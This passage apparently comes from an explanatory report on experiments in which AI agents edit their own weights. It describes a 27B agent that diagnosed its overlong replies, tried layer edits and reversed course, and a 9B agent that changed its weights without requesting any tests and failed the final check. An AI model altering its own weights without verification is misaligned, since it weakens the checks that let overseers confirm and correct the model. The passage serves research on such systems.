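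Forecasts like those of Xie and colleagues could help limit compute-heavy tests to promising edits. They could save even more compute on restarts, because Shen and colleagues needed hundreds of continuations to find each restart point by measurement.

The agent's diagnosis does not have to be completely right at first. The 27B agent correctly identified its long replies as the problem, but its edits to two layers had no clear effect. An edit to a third layer seemed to make the replies longer, so the agent reversed its direction and eventually found the version it kept. A 9B agent in the same experiment edited its weights without requesting any tests, and its edit failed the final check.
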